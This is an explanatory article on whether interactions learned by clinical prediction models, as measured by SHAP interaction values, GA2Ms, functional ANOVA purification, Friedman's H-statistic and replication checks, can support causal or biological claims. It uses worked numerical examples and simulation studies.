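# Can feature interactions learned by clinical prediction models support causal or biological claims about disease?

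## Feature interactions and the three claims made from them

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) examined a model that predicts kidney failure. They found that a high white-blood-cell count raised the predicted risk more in patients who also had high blood urea nitrogen (a blood measure that rises when the kidneys filter poorly), and wrote that this "supports the notion that inflammation may interact with high blood urea nitrogen" to speed the loss of kidney function. Can a pattern that a model has learned from patients' records support a claim about what causes a disease or how the disease works?

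A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a health outcome from recorded features. For example, SCORE2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from their age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. Newer models often use hundreds of features and combine thousands of small decision trees, so nobody can tell how they reach a prediction just by inspecting them. Researchers therefore use explanation tools, which divide a prediction into contributions from single features and sometimes from pairs. A feature interaction occurs when one feature's contribution depends on the value of another. On a plot, the curve for a feature's contribution might be steep for older patients and nearly flat for younger ones, and researchers are easily tempted to look for a biological reason for the difference.

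### What a prediction model learns

Developers train a prediction model on patients whose outcomes they already know. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with what happened and adjusts the model to reduce the error. According to *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018), this requires only a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a metric for judging the result. Medical experts still have to choose the outcome, the candidate inputs and the database. The algorithm then needs no expert, and its mapping is often far better than any an expert could propose.

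This procedure does not distinguish a cause of the disease from anything else that accompanies it. A marker, a measured quantity that reflects a disease process whether or not it causes anything, can improve a model's predictions just as much as a cause can. Hernán and colleagues point out that an earlier hospital stay may predict death in patients with heart failure, but this does not mean that refusing admissions would lower mortality. Predictions also improve with associations created by a confounder, which is a common cause of an exposure and the outcome. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, give the example of diabetes, which damages the kidneys and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, so that an insulin prescription predicts kidney disease without causing it. Selecting patients on a collider, a common effect of two variables, also creates an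 association between those variables. For example, old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital. Younger inpatients needed some serious reason to be there, such as kidney disease, so greater age can predict less kidney disease in a database of inpatients.

One of Hernán and colleagues' examples is an interaction between maternal smoking and birthweight. Smoking during pregnancy endangers babies, yet among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. The usual explanation is that a baby who is small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, is in greater danger than one who is small because of smoking. A model with both features would predict deaths more accurately if it learned this reversal, but anyone who read the reversal as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that smoking protects small babies.

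So a model's predictive accuracy gives no assurance about causes. A developer can check predictions against outcomes in new patients, but no such check exists for a causal estimate from observational records, because nobody observes how the same patients would have fared under a different exposure.

### A difference of differences

The simplest interaction involves two features that are each either absent (0) or present (1). Write f(1,0) for the predicted risk of a patient who has the first feature and lacks the second, with everything else about the patient held fixed, and likewise for the other combinations. The interaction is then

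f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, use invented risks that make the arithmetic easy to follow:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 4% | 12% |
| A present | 8% | 20% |

Factor A adds 4 percentage points to the risk when B is absent (8 − 4) and 8 points when B is present (20 − 12). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 4 points, which matches the formula (20 − 8 − 12 + 4 = 4). Factor B adds 8 points without A and 12 points with it, so the difference is again 4. If the risk with both factors were 16%, their separate effects would add up exactly and the interaction would be zero. If it were 13%, the interaction would be −3 points, and the two factors together would raise the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. These results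 depend on comparing risks by subtraction. If risks are compared as ratios, the joint effect in the same table is smaller than expected. For a blood test, 0 and 1 stand for any two values the analyst chooses to compare.

The formula works for any f, which is where much of the confusion starts. If the four numbers are a model's outputs, the result describes the model. If they are the shares of patients in each cell who fell ill, it describes those patients. The result is about causes only if the numbers are the risks that would follow from setting A and B to the stated values.

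### Prediction, cause and mechanism

A researcher who plots an interaction may be making a predictive claim, that the pair of features improves prediction. Researchers can settle this by fitting the model with and without the interaction and comparing the two versions on new patients. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) lists better prediction among the ordinary reasons for modelling an interaction, since the model may fit better with the extra flexibility. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) makes only this predictive claim. It ranks pairs of features by the strength of their interaction and describes the values as model-based predictive contributions.

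The causal claim is that the effect of changing one feature depends on the level of the other. For the kidney model, it might mean that lowering urea would protect patients with high white-cell counts more than it would protect other patients. This is a prediction about the effect of a treatment, and a model can predict outcomes very well even if its training data contain no evidence about that effect.

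The biological claim is that both factors take part in the same mechanism that produces the outcome, which is called biological interaction. Kowall and colleagues cite phenylketonuria, a clear example because the disease requires both an inherited predisposition and phenylalanine in the diet. The sentence from Lundberg and colleagues contains a predictive finding and a biological hypothesis but does not state the causal claim needed to connect them.

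### One intervention or two

The causal claim comes in two versions, which VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates by counting interventions. Let Y be the outcome, and let E[Y] denote its average. Write Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcomes a person would have if someone set exposure A to 1 or to 0. Effect modification by B, on the scale of differences, means that

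E[Y₁ | B=1] − E[Y₀ | B=1] ≠ E[Y₁ | B=0] − E[Y₀ | B=0].

Someone intervenes on A, and B merely sorts people into groups. B need not be a cause of anything, though it must not itself be an effect of A. Causal interaction involves a second intervention. With Y₁₀ for the outcome if someone set A to 1 and B to 0, and so on, it means that

E[Y₁₁] − E[Y₀₁] ≠ E[Y₁₀] − E[Y₀₀].

VanderWeele uses hair colour to show how the first claim can hold without the second. Suppose that a drug for high blood pressure works better in people with a certain genotype, and that the genotype also influences hair colour. In a randomised trial, the drug's effect would differ between dark-haired and fair-haired patients. This finding would be true, and a doctor with a limited supply of the drug could use it to decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug worked.

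A causal interaction can also exist without effect modification. VanderWeele gives the hypothetical example of a weight-loss drug for children that takes off 12 units of weight if someone makes them exercise and 7 if someone prevents it. But the children who choose to exercise also eat more sugar, which makes the drug less effective. When the children choose for themselves, the drug takes off 10 units in both the active and inactive groups, so there is no effect modification. Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, as VanderWeele acknowledges, though a partial one would not.

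Effect modification and causal interaction also need different evidence. To show effect modification, an analyst must control for the confounders of only one exposure, which can be done by randomising it, whereas causal interaction requires controlling for the confounders of both. VanderWeele and Knol describe a randomised trial of housing for homeless adults in which the benefit might be larger for people with at least part-time work. A city could use that result to decide whom to house first, but not to conclude that finding people jobs would make the housing work better, because employment was not randomised and may only be a proxy for mental health.

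Researchers often blur this distinction. The scoping review *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* examined 107 studies of race and ethnicity as effect modifiers and found 23 that described their approach only with words such as "interaction" or "stratification". About four others made the opposite error, raising concerns about confounding of the modifier, which researchers do not need to remove when studying effect modification.

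A typical prediction model satisfies neither set of requirements. Its developers chose the features for predictive accuracy, and Carriero and colleagues observe that the assumptions behind a causal estimate typically hold for at most one variable in a model. When the features are two blood tests, it is also hard to say what the intervention would be. Nobody sets a white-cell count directly. Antibiotics and chemotherapy can both lower it, but they do so in such different ways that there is no reason to expect the same effect on the kidneys.

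### From causal interaction to biology

Even if an analyst has controlled both sets of confounders and found a causal interaction, the exposures may not interact biologically. VanderWeele and Knol show this with a small example taken from earlier work on cancer. A disease requires two independent steps, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the chance of the first step to 2%, the other raises the chance of the second step to 5%, and neither affects the other's step. The risk of disease is then 0.01% with no exposure, 0.02% with the first alone, 0.05% with the second alone and 0.10% with both. The interaction is 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.04 percentage points, four times the baseline risk.

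A stricter test is whether the risk with both exposures exceeds the sum of the risks with each alone. If it does, and there is no confounding, some people must be susceptible to falling ill under both exposures but not under just one. VanderWeele and Knol call this a mechanistic interaction, in the limited sense that the two exposures together trigger the disease. The invented risks in the table above do not pass (20 − 8 − 12 = 0), even though their interaction is positive. They would pass a weaker version, but that version assumes that neither factor ever protects anyone, which cannot be verified from data.

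The two-step disease passes the stricter test, since 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 is greater than zero. So even if some people need both exposures to fall ill, that doesn't show that the exposures act on each other. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that analysts can't infer the underlying biology directly from any form of interaction they can assess with data, so researchers have to study the mechanism itself.

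### Describe, predict, explain

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) draws these distinctions in general form, sorting modelling by its purpose. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of a dataset, predictive modelling produces values for new observations, and explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses. Hernán and colleagues draw much the same division but find "explanation" a misleading name for causal inference, because a randomised trial can measure an effect whose mechanism nobody understands.

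One might think that a model good enough at prediction would end up resembling the true explanation. Shmueli's reply starts from the expected squared error of a prediction, which is the sum of three terms:

Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂).

A model's prediction error combines variation in the outcome that no model could remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from estimating it on a limited sample. A scientist testing a theory wants the bias as small as possible, whereas a developer wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. The wrong model therefore sometimes predicts better than the right one. When there are few patients, leaving out a real interaction may improve prediction, so its absence from an accurate model is not evidence against it.

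Shmueli also separates the constructs in a theory from the measurements in a dataset. A predictive model uses only the measurements, such as a white-cell count, which is one imperfect measure of the construct of inflammation.

Carriero and colleagues apply the framework to explanation tools and conclude that these tools provide description, whatever they are called. Training minimizes the gap between predicted and observed outcomes, which does not require causal knowledge. The resulting model contains associations from the development data. An explanation tool recovers those associations, so its output describes the model and, through the model, the patients who supplied the data. In a simulation where the researchers set the causes, the feature with the strongest association had no effect on the disease. The same limitation applies to models simple enough to read directly, because their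 coefficients are also associations.

Some developers do build causal knowledge into their models, for example by choosing features on causal grounds or by designing a model to estimate the effect of one particular treatment. Carriero and colleagues accept this but argue that it justifies a causal interpretation of that treatment only. Their argument is stronger for interactions than for single features, because a causal interaction requires both variables to meet the conditions. Even calling a reported interaction a "description" may overstate it, since Carriero and colleagues warn that tools which simplify a complex model for human readers can lose strong interactions.

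Learned interactions can still be useful to science. Shmueli argues that predictive modelling can uncover possible causal mechanisms that nobody had proposed. *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends using explanation tools to pick candidate genes, proteins and pathways for laboratory validation or formal causal analysis. On that view, Lundberg and colleagues had a reason to look further into inflammation and urea. Whether they also had evidence for the hypothesis depends on how many other arrangements of causes, markers and patient selection would have produced the same plot.

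## How an interaction is measured in a trained model

Lundberg and colleagues drew their plot of white cells and urea by reducing a model of 2,300 decision trees to one number per patient for that pair of features. Researchers have several methods for doing this, and one can detect an interaction in a model where another detects none.

### How boosted trees come to contain interactions

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their urea is above a threshold, and assigns a number to each final group. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees. It starts with the same prediction for everyone and calculates each patient's residual, which is roughly the gap between the outcome and the current prediction. It then grows a small tree that predicts the residuals, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the current prediction, and repeats with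 the new residuals. In the kidney model the fraction was 0.003, and each patient went through at most five questions per tree. The model's output is the sum over all the trees. For a yes-or-no outcome this sum is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and a final step converts it to p.

A tree that splits patients only once depends on one feature, so a sum of such trees contains no interactions. An interaction requires a tree that splits on a second feature after the first. For example, a tree might split on urea, and then on white cell count only if urea is high. White cell count then affects the output only for patients with high urea. The algorithm never tests for interactions; they arise as a by-product of repeatedly adding the split that most reduces the error.

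Two features can also share a tree without interacting. If the tree splits on white cell count in both branches, and a high count adds the same amount in each, the output is the sum of two separate effects. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a rule with several features may reflect only the separate effects of correlated features. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) tried counting how often two features appeared on the same path through a tree, but on synthetic data the counts matched the true interactions poorly. Analysts therefore work from the output of the whole model. The 333 features in the kidney data form 55,278 pairs to examine.

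### Dividing a prediction among features

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players join one at a time, each receives the amount by which they raise the winnings, and the rule averages these amounts over every possible joining order. Lundberg and colleagues treat the features as players and a patient's prediction as the winnings. Let fₓ(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep patient x's values and the analyst "removes" the others, which means averaging over values that other patients have. With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

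φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [fₓ(P ∪ {i}) − fₓ(P)],

where the sum runs over all M! orderings of the features and P is the set of features that come before i. The values for one patient add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction.

The SHAP interaction value extends this to pairs. Its building block is a difference of differences,

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = fₓ(S ∪ {i, j}) − fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S ∪ {j}) + fₓ(S),

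and the value itself is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] ∇ᵢⱼ(S),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in the set. The weights produce an average of ∇ᵢⱼ in which each size of set counts equally. The 2 in the denominator splits that average between Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. A feature's main effect is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its interaction values.

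Take the model f = x₁·x₂, in which the two features are independent and each is present in half of all patients. For a patient who has both, the prediction is 1. Removing either feature lowers the average output to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0.25. Since there are no other features, S can only be the empty set, and the second difference is

1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The formula assigns 0.125 to Φ₁₂ and 0.125 to Φ₂₁. Each feature raises the prediction by 0.25 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.375. Subtracting its 0.125 share of the interaction leaves a main effect of 0.25. The average prediction, the two main effects and the two halves of the interaction add up to the model's prediction of 1.

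The difference of differences is 1 when calculated directly from the model's four possible outputs. That calculation compares the patient with people who lack the features, while the SHAP version compares the patient with an average person, so its result depends on how common the features are. For the same model, the SHAP difference of differences would be 0.9² = 0.81 if each feature were present in 10% of patients, and 0.01 if each were present in 90%.

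The sign also depends on the patient. For someone who has only one of the two features, the second difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, and for someone with neither it is +0.25 again. A researcher who reports that two features "interact positively" therefore has to specify which patients this applies to.

With more than two features, a pair's value also includes part of any larger interaction that involves both features. In the model x₁·x₂·x₃, with independent features each present in half of patients, the second difference for x₁ and x₂ in a patient with all three is 0.125 when the analyst removes x₃ and 0.25 when the analyst keeps it. The formula averages these to 0.1875. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) lists several alternative interaction indices, including the Shapley Taylor and Faithful Shapley indices. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that the Faithful Shapley index for pairs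 can represent a model reliably only if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Trees with five successive splits can easily contain such interactions.

### What it means to remove a feature

All of these calculations depend on what the analyst puts in place of a removed feature. The choice made no difference in the first example because its features were independent. Another example uses a model with no interaction, f = x₁ + x₂. Each feature is again present in half of patients, but 90% of those who have one also have the other. The patient has both features.

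Marginal averaging draws the removed feature's value from all patients, so removing x₂ gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Conditional averaging draws it only from patients with the same values for the remaining features. Since 90% of patients with x₁ also have x₂, the result is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The last column of the table uses a third rule, which is common in software for tree models.

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, one tree |
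|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second difference | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Marginal averaging correctly gives an interaction of zero. Conditional averaging gives 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 1 = −0.8, which comes entirely from the correlation. Once x₁ is known to be present, learning x₂ changes the expected prediction very little, and the formula counts this overlap as a negative interaction. The ordinary SHAP values do not reveal the problem, because each feature gets 0.5 under both rules. For patients with neither feature, the conditional result is +0.8, so a plot would show a strong, orderly pattern even though the model only adds two numbers.

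TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, approximates conditional averaging. It follows the patient's values at splits on retained features, and at splits on removed features it averages both branches, weighted by the number of training patients who went down each. Suppose one tree represents x₁ + x₂ and splits on x₁ first, and the patient has both features. If the analyst removes x₂, the algorithm follows the branch for patients with x₁, where 90% also have x₂, and returns 1.9. If the analyst removes x₁, it weights the two branches equally and returns 1.5. The second difference is −0.4, and the SHAP values are 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, even though the features play identical roles in the function. If boosting had instead produced two trees with one split each, the same function would have no measured interaction and SHAP values of 0.5 for each feature.

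The path-dependent rule is often the default. SHAP, the main software library for these methods, applies it to tree models unless the user supplies a background dataset. The shapiq library, which can compute interactions under either rule, also defaults to it. Lundberg and colleagues calculate interaction values by running the path-dependent algorithm twice, once with the second feature present and once with it absent, so any correlation between white cells and urea could have affected their plot.

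SHAP's other option for trees, called "interventional", uses marginal averaging. The intervention is on the model's inputs. An analyst changes a number in a patient's record and recalculates the prediction, without changing anything about the patient.

Marginal averaging combines feature values that never occur together, such as a diagnosis of anaemia with a normal haematocrit, and the model's output for such a patient is an extrapolation. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, argue that the right averaging rule depends on the clinical question. Marginal values show how the prediction would change, on average, if someone replaced a random patient's value for a feature with this patient's value. Conditional values compare the predictions for two groups of real patients, one of which matches this patient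 on one more feature than the other. Other methods assume a causal diagram and add causes before their effects, but if the diagram is wrong, the explanation may be wrong as well.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares how marginal and conditional averaging rank features by their importance to individual predictions, using random forests (models that average many trees) on six real datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.47 for house prices to 0.82 for medical insurance charges. The rankings changed most for strongly correlated features. Marginal averaging is safer for determining whether a model contains an interaction, because it can't make a purely additive model appear to contain one.

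### Models built to show their interactions

A GA2M avoids the need to extract interactions from thousands of trees, because its designers restrict what it can contain. Lou and colleagues give it the form

g(E[y]) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome and g is a fixed transformation, such as log-odds. Each fᵢ is a curve that an analyst can plot, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that fits on a heat map.

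Fitting takes two stages. The first uses boosting to find the best curves without including any pairs. The second freezes the curves and fits surfaces to the residuals. Fitting a full surface for every pair would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick ranking method called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts the range of each feature once, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every available position for the cuts and keeps the best. It then ranks the pairs by the squared error of their four-group models, smallest first, and the analyst chooses how many of the top pairs to include.

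Limiting interactions to pairs lost little accuracy on ten datasets, none of them clinical. Compared with a model made of curves alone, GA2Ms reduced the average error by 16% on the five tasks with a numerical outcome and by 19% on the five with two classes. Random forests, which can contain interactions of any size, reduced it by 17% and 21%.

Correlated features can distort the ranking. If x₃ closely follows x₂, a real interaction between x₁ and x₂ makes x₁ and x₃ appear to interact too. Lou and colleagues point out that any method that examines pairs in isolation has this problem. To address it, they fit the chosen pairs together, expecting the false pair to lose weight. Many blood tests rise and fall together, so the pair that a clinical GA2M displays may reflect an interaction between a different pair.

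### Purifying an interaction

Even when the model is fully visible, an analyst can draw it in contradictory ways. Write OR(x₁, x₂) for a function that equals 1 if at least one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Then

x₁·x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − OR(x₁, x₂).

The version on the left has flat curves and a positive surface, which suggests that the features matter only in combination. The version on the right has an effect for each feature and a negative surface, which suggests that either feature makes the other unnecessary. Both versions give every patient the same prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* and found such contradictions in GA2Ms trained on real datasets. A regression model with a product term has the same ambiguity. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so measuring both features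 from −1 instead of 0 removes the main effects.

Their solution is to count as interaction only what the curves cannot express. This corresponds to a standard decomposition called functional ANOVA, in which every row and column of an interaction table must average zero. To reach it, the algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from the table and adds it to the matching curve, repeating until nothing remains to move. The predictions stay the same throughout. For x₁·x₂ with all four combinations equally common, the steps are:

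| | x₁=0, x₂=0 | x₁=0, x₂=1 | x₁=1, x₂=0 | x₁=1, x₂=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After moving the averages for x₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After moving the averages for x₂ | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row matches the second differences from the SHAP calculation for the same model, including the change of sign between patients. Starting from the version with OR gives the same row.

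The averages have to reflect how common each combination of features is, so a purified interaction also depends on the population. If 90% of patients with one feature have the other, as in the additive example, the purified surface for x₁·x₂ is 0.05 for patients with both or neither and −0.45 for the rest. The model x₁ + x₂ still has a purified interaction of exactly zero, because its single-feature curves capture the whole model. Purification can therefore account for correlation without counting it as interaction, unlike conditional SHAP values. In practice the analyst has to estimate the frequencies, and Lengerich and colleagues try equal weights, observed frequencies and a smoothed version of the observed frequencies. These weights can differ a good deal for combinations that few patients have.

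### Friedman's H-statistic

SHAP interaction values describe one patient at a time. Friedman and Popescu proposed a single number for the strength of an interaction across a whole dataset in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when an analyst sets one or two features to chosen values in everyone's record and leaves the other features alone. Write Fᵢ, Fⱼ and Fᵢⱼ for the partial dependence on feature i, on feature j and on both, each shifted to average zero. Then

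H²ᵢⱼ = Σ [Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ − Fⱼ]² / Σ Fᵢⱼ²,

where both sums run over the patients. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained. For x₁·x₂ with independent, equally common features, the numerator averages 0.0625 and the denominator 0.1875, so H² is one third. With the 90% overlap it falls to one eleventh. For x₁ + x₂ it is zero whatever the correlation, because partial dependence uses marginal averaging.

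Squaring removes the sign, so H² cannot show whether two features strengthen or weaken each other. Because H² is a ratio, a pair that hardly affects the prediction can score highly if most of its small effect is interaction. Like other marginal methods, it can produce spurious interactions in regions with few patients, as Lou and colleagues warn. H² is rarely exactly zero in a fitted model, so Friedman and Popescu suggest also calculating it for models fitted to artificial datasets that contain no interactions, to learn what values arise by chance.

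### Synergy, redundancy and the minus sign

Two features are synergistic if they are worth more together than separately, and redundant if they carry overlapping information. In the worked examples, a synergistic feature adds more when it joins second, and a redundant one adds less. In x₁·x₂, a feature adds 0.25 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second. In the correlated sum with conditional averaging, it adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second. A SHAP value hides this difference because it averages over the orders. According to *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025), researchers usually need separate measures for synergy and redundancy. The paper proposes a single scale based on this dependence on order. Synergy is close to −1 on that scale, so readers have to check which sign a tool uses for synergy and which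 for redundancy.

Enouen and Liu use conditional averaging and measure the covariance between the interaction term and the model's output across patients. They classify an interaction as synergy if the covariance is positive and as redundancy if it is negative. This rule correctly classifies the product as synergy (covariance 0.0625) and the correlated sum as redundancy (covariance −0.72).

Some researchers instead look for interactions in the accuracy of the predictions, by checking whether two features together explain more of the variation in an outcome than the sum of what each explains alone. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show that this surplus can appear without an interaction and be absent when there is one. In one of their examples, exam points equal 4 for doing the homework plus 2 for attending a review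 session, with no interaction. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone explains none of the variation in points, because students who attend gain 2 points from the session but are less likely to have done the homework. Homework alone explains 2.25 units of variance, and the two together explain 3. The surplus of 0.75 arises because the two features are negatively correlated but both raise the score.

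In König and colleagues' second example, redundancy between two features masks their interaction. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, and the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and together they explain all of it, just as they would if they were independent and there were no product term. The interaction adds 26% of the variance to what the pair explains, and redundancy subtracts the same amount. König and colleagues separate the two effects by fitting the best additive model and measuring how much variance only the interaction can explain. This compares models with and without the interaction, which is a better test than comparing models with and without a feature.

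A negative interaction can still have more than one meaning after an analyst has dealt with correlation. Oh compares two models with independent features, each high in half of cases. In the first, the output is 1 if either feature is high, and the patient has both. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because each feature makes the other unnecessary. In the second, the output is 1 only if both are high, and the patient has just one. The second difference is again 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but here it is negative because the high feature has no effect without the other. If interpreted biologically, the first model would suggest two alternative routes to a disease, and the second a single route that needs both factors.

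Oh separates these cases by checking whether the patient's remaining features reproduce the lost effect. On models fitted to simulated data, this identified about three quarters of each kind. Rules that used only the feature's own effect and the interaction value never distinguished them. Extra information from ordinary SHAP values worked about as well as Oh's method, so anyone who already uses SHAP can get the missing information.

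The sign of an interaction depends heavily on the comparison, as in Oh's model of medical insurance charges. The model predicts high charges for smokers, especially obese ones. The interaction between smoking and their other features added an average of $7,198 to the prediction for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted an average of $8,804 for smokers with a lower index. A researcher who saw only the second result might look for something that protects thinner smokers, when the model had learned only that smoking is associated with a larger increase in charges among obese people.

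## Whether the interaction is in the data or only in the model

SHAP interaction values, purified surfaces and H² all describe one trained model. If researchers retrained the model on other patients from the same population, the interaction might shrink, change sign or disappear. Even if it appeared every time, it might come from a curved effect of a single feature. Both problems arise even when researchers make no causal claim.

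### How many patients it takes to see an interaction

Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, tested whether SHAP values reveal an interaction they had built into simulated data. They started from two Swedish cohorts with 24,725 men and 23,045 women aged 45 to 83, of whom 21,978 died over 20 years. They then simulated studies of the same size (47,770 people) in which a healthy diet lowered the odds of death more in women than in men. The odds ratio for a healthy diet was always 0.75 in men and was 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60 in women, with 1,000 replications of each scenario.

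Orsini and colleagues analysed every simulated study in two ways. In one, they fitted a logistic regression with a product term for diet and sex, and used a standard test of whether its coefficient differed from zero. In the other, they trained XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, on the same features without the product term. They then averaged the model's SHAP values for diet in each of the four combinations of diet and sex, and converted the differences into an odds ratio for each sex.

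| Odds ratio in women (0.75 in men) | Logistic test detects the interaction | Logistic regression gives the right sign | SHAP gives the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages for the sign are less reassuring than they look because an estimated difference of any size counts. If diet had the same effect in both sexes, an unbiased method would still show a larger benefit for women in about half of the studies, so the 86% is better compared with 50% than with zero. Orsini and colleagues simulated only genuine interactions, so their results do not measure false positives, or how often a SHAP plot would suggest an interaction that does not exist.

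SHAP also tended to make the interaction look smaller than it was. In the real cohorts, logistic regression gave odds ratios of 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, while the SHAP versions were 0.74 and 0.72. The logistic test gave a p-value of 0.156. Orsini and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against an interaction, because the test had only a 28% chance (its power) of detecting one of this size.

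Power is low because an interaction is a difference between two effects, each estimated from only part of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimate for one sex has twice the variance of the estimate for everyone, and the difference between the sexes has four times the variance. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. In the weakest Swedish scenario, the interaction is about a fifth of the diet effect in log-odds, so detecting it takes almost 90 times as many people as detecting the diet effect. Reaching the usual 80% power would take roughly 190,000 participants.

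Low power also exaggerates the interactions that reach significance. The estimate in the real cohorts was 1.42 standard errors from zero, and significance requires 1.96. If the true interaction were as large as that estimate, a study of this size would find it significant only when it overestimated the interaction by at least about 40%.

### Interactions learned from noise

False positives are a serious problem when an analyst searches every pair. If no interactions existed, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about 2,800 of the 55,278 pairs in the kidney data. Using interaction scores without a test is no safer, because a fitted model also fits noise and so has some interaction on nearly every pair, as Gao and Sun (2026) point out in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. They simulated datasets of 20,000 records and 50 features with no interactions, where the outcome was a sum of single-feature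 curves plus noise. When they trained XGBoost on a third of the records and kept every pair whose interaction was at least 2% of the spread of the predictions, they found about three false pairs per dataset.

Their own method, LENS, trains a second model on separate records. For each pair of features, it calculates a partial dependence table from each model and removes the features' individual effects, leaving only the interaction. It then compares the two tables cell by cell. LENS keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces at least a quarter of the first model's pattern and the reproduced part is large enough to matter. It applies a single correction for the number of pairs tested. In simulated data without interactions, LENS with XGBoost returned a pair in 7 of 120 datasets.

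In a dataset of 678,013 French motor insurance policies, the strongest interaction in one model was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between a car's age and the region was the fifth strongest of 36, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Each model had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and the two models' corrections did not match. A clinical model could make the same mistake by learning a separate effect of age for each uncommon diagnosis.

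Smaller datasets gave less stable results. On 10,459 credit applications, LENS kept an average of two out of 253 pairs, and the lists from different random splits barely overlapped. Gao and Sun think a short, changeable list accurately reflects the data when interactions are weak.

### Curves that imitate interactions

More data will reduce noise, but it will not correct a model that has the wrong form. Suppose that the outcome is y = x₁² and that x₂ has no part in it. Both features are standard normal, with correlation ρ. An analyst who expects straight-line effects fits

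y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c·x₁x₂.

The linear terms get coefficients of zero, because the features are symmetric around zero. The coefficient c is then the covariance of x₁² and x₁x₂ divided by the variance of x₁x₂. For normal features, E[x₁³x₂] = 3ρ and E[x₁²x₂²] = 1 + 2ρ², so

Cov(x₁², x₁x₂) = 3ρ − ρ = 2ρ,

Var(x₁x₂) = 1 + 2ρ² − ρ² = 1 + ρ²,

c = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²).

At ρ = 0.5, the product x₁x₂ has a coefficient of 0.8 and accounts for 40% of the variance of an outcome that contains no interaction. This happens because x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁ when x₁ is far from zero, so the product tends to be large when x₁² is large. A larger sample would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not move it toward zero.

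A real interaction can also be mistaken for separate curved effects of each variable. If the outcome is x₁x₂ and the analyst fits only x₁² and x₂², each square gets a coefficient of ρ/(1 + ρ²). At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that coefficient is 0.4, and the two squares together account for 64% of the variance in the outcome.

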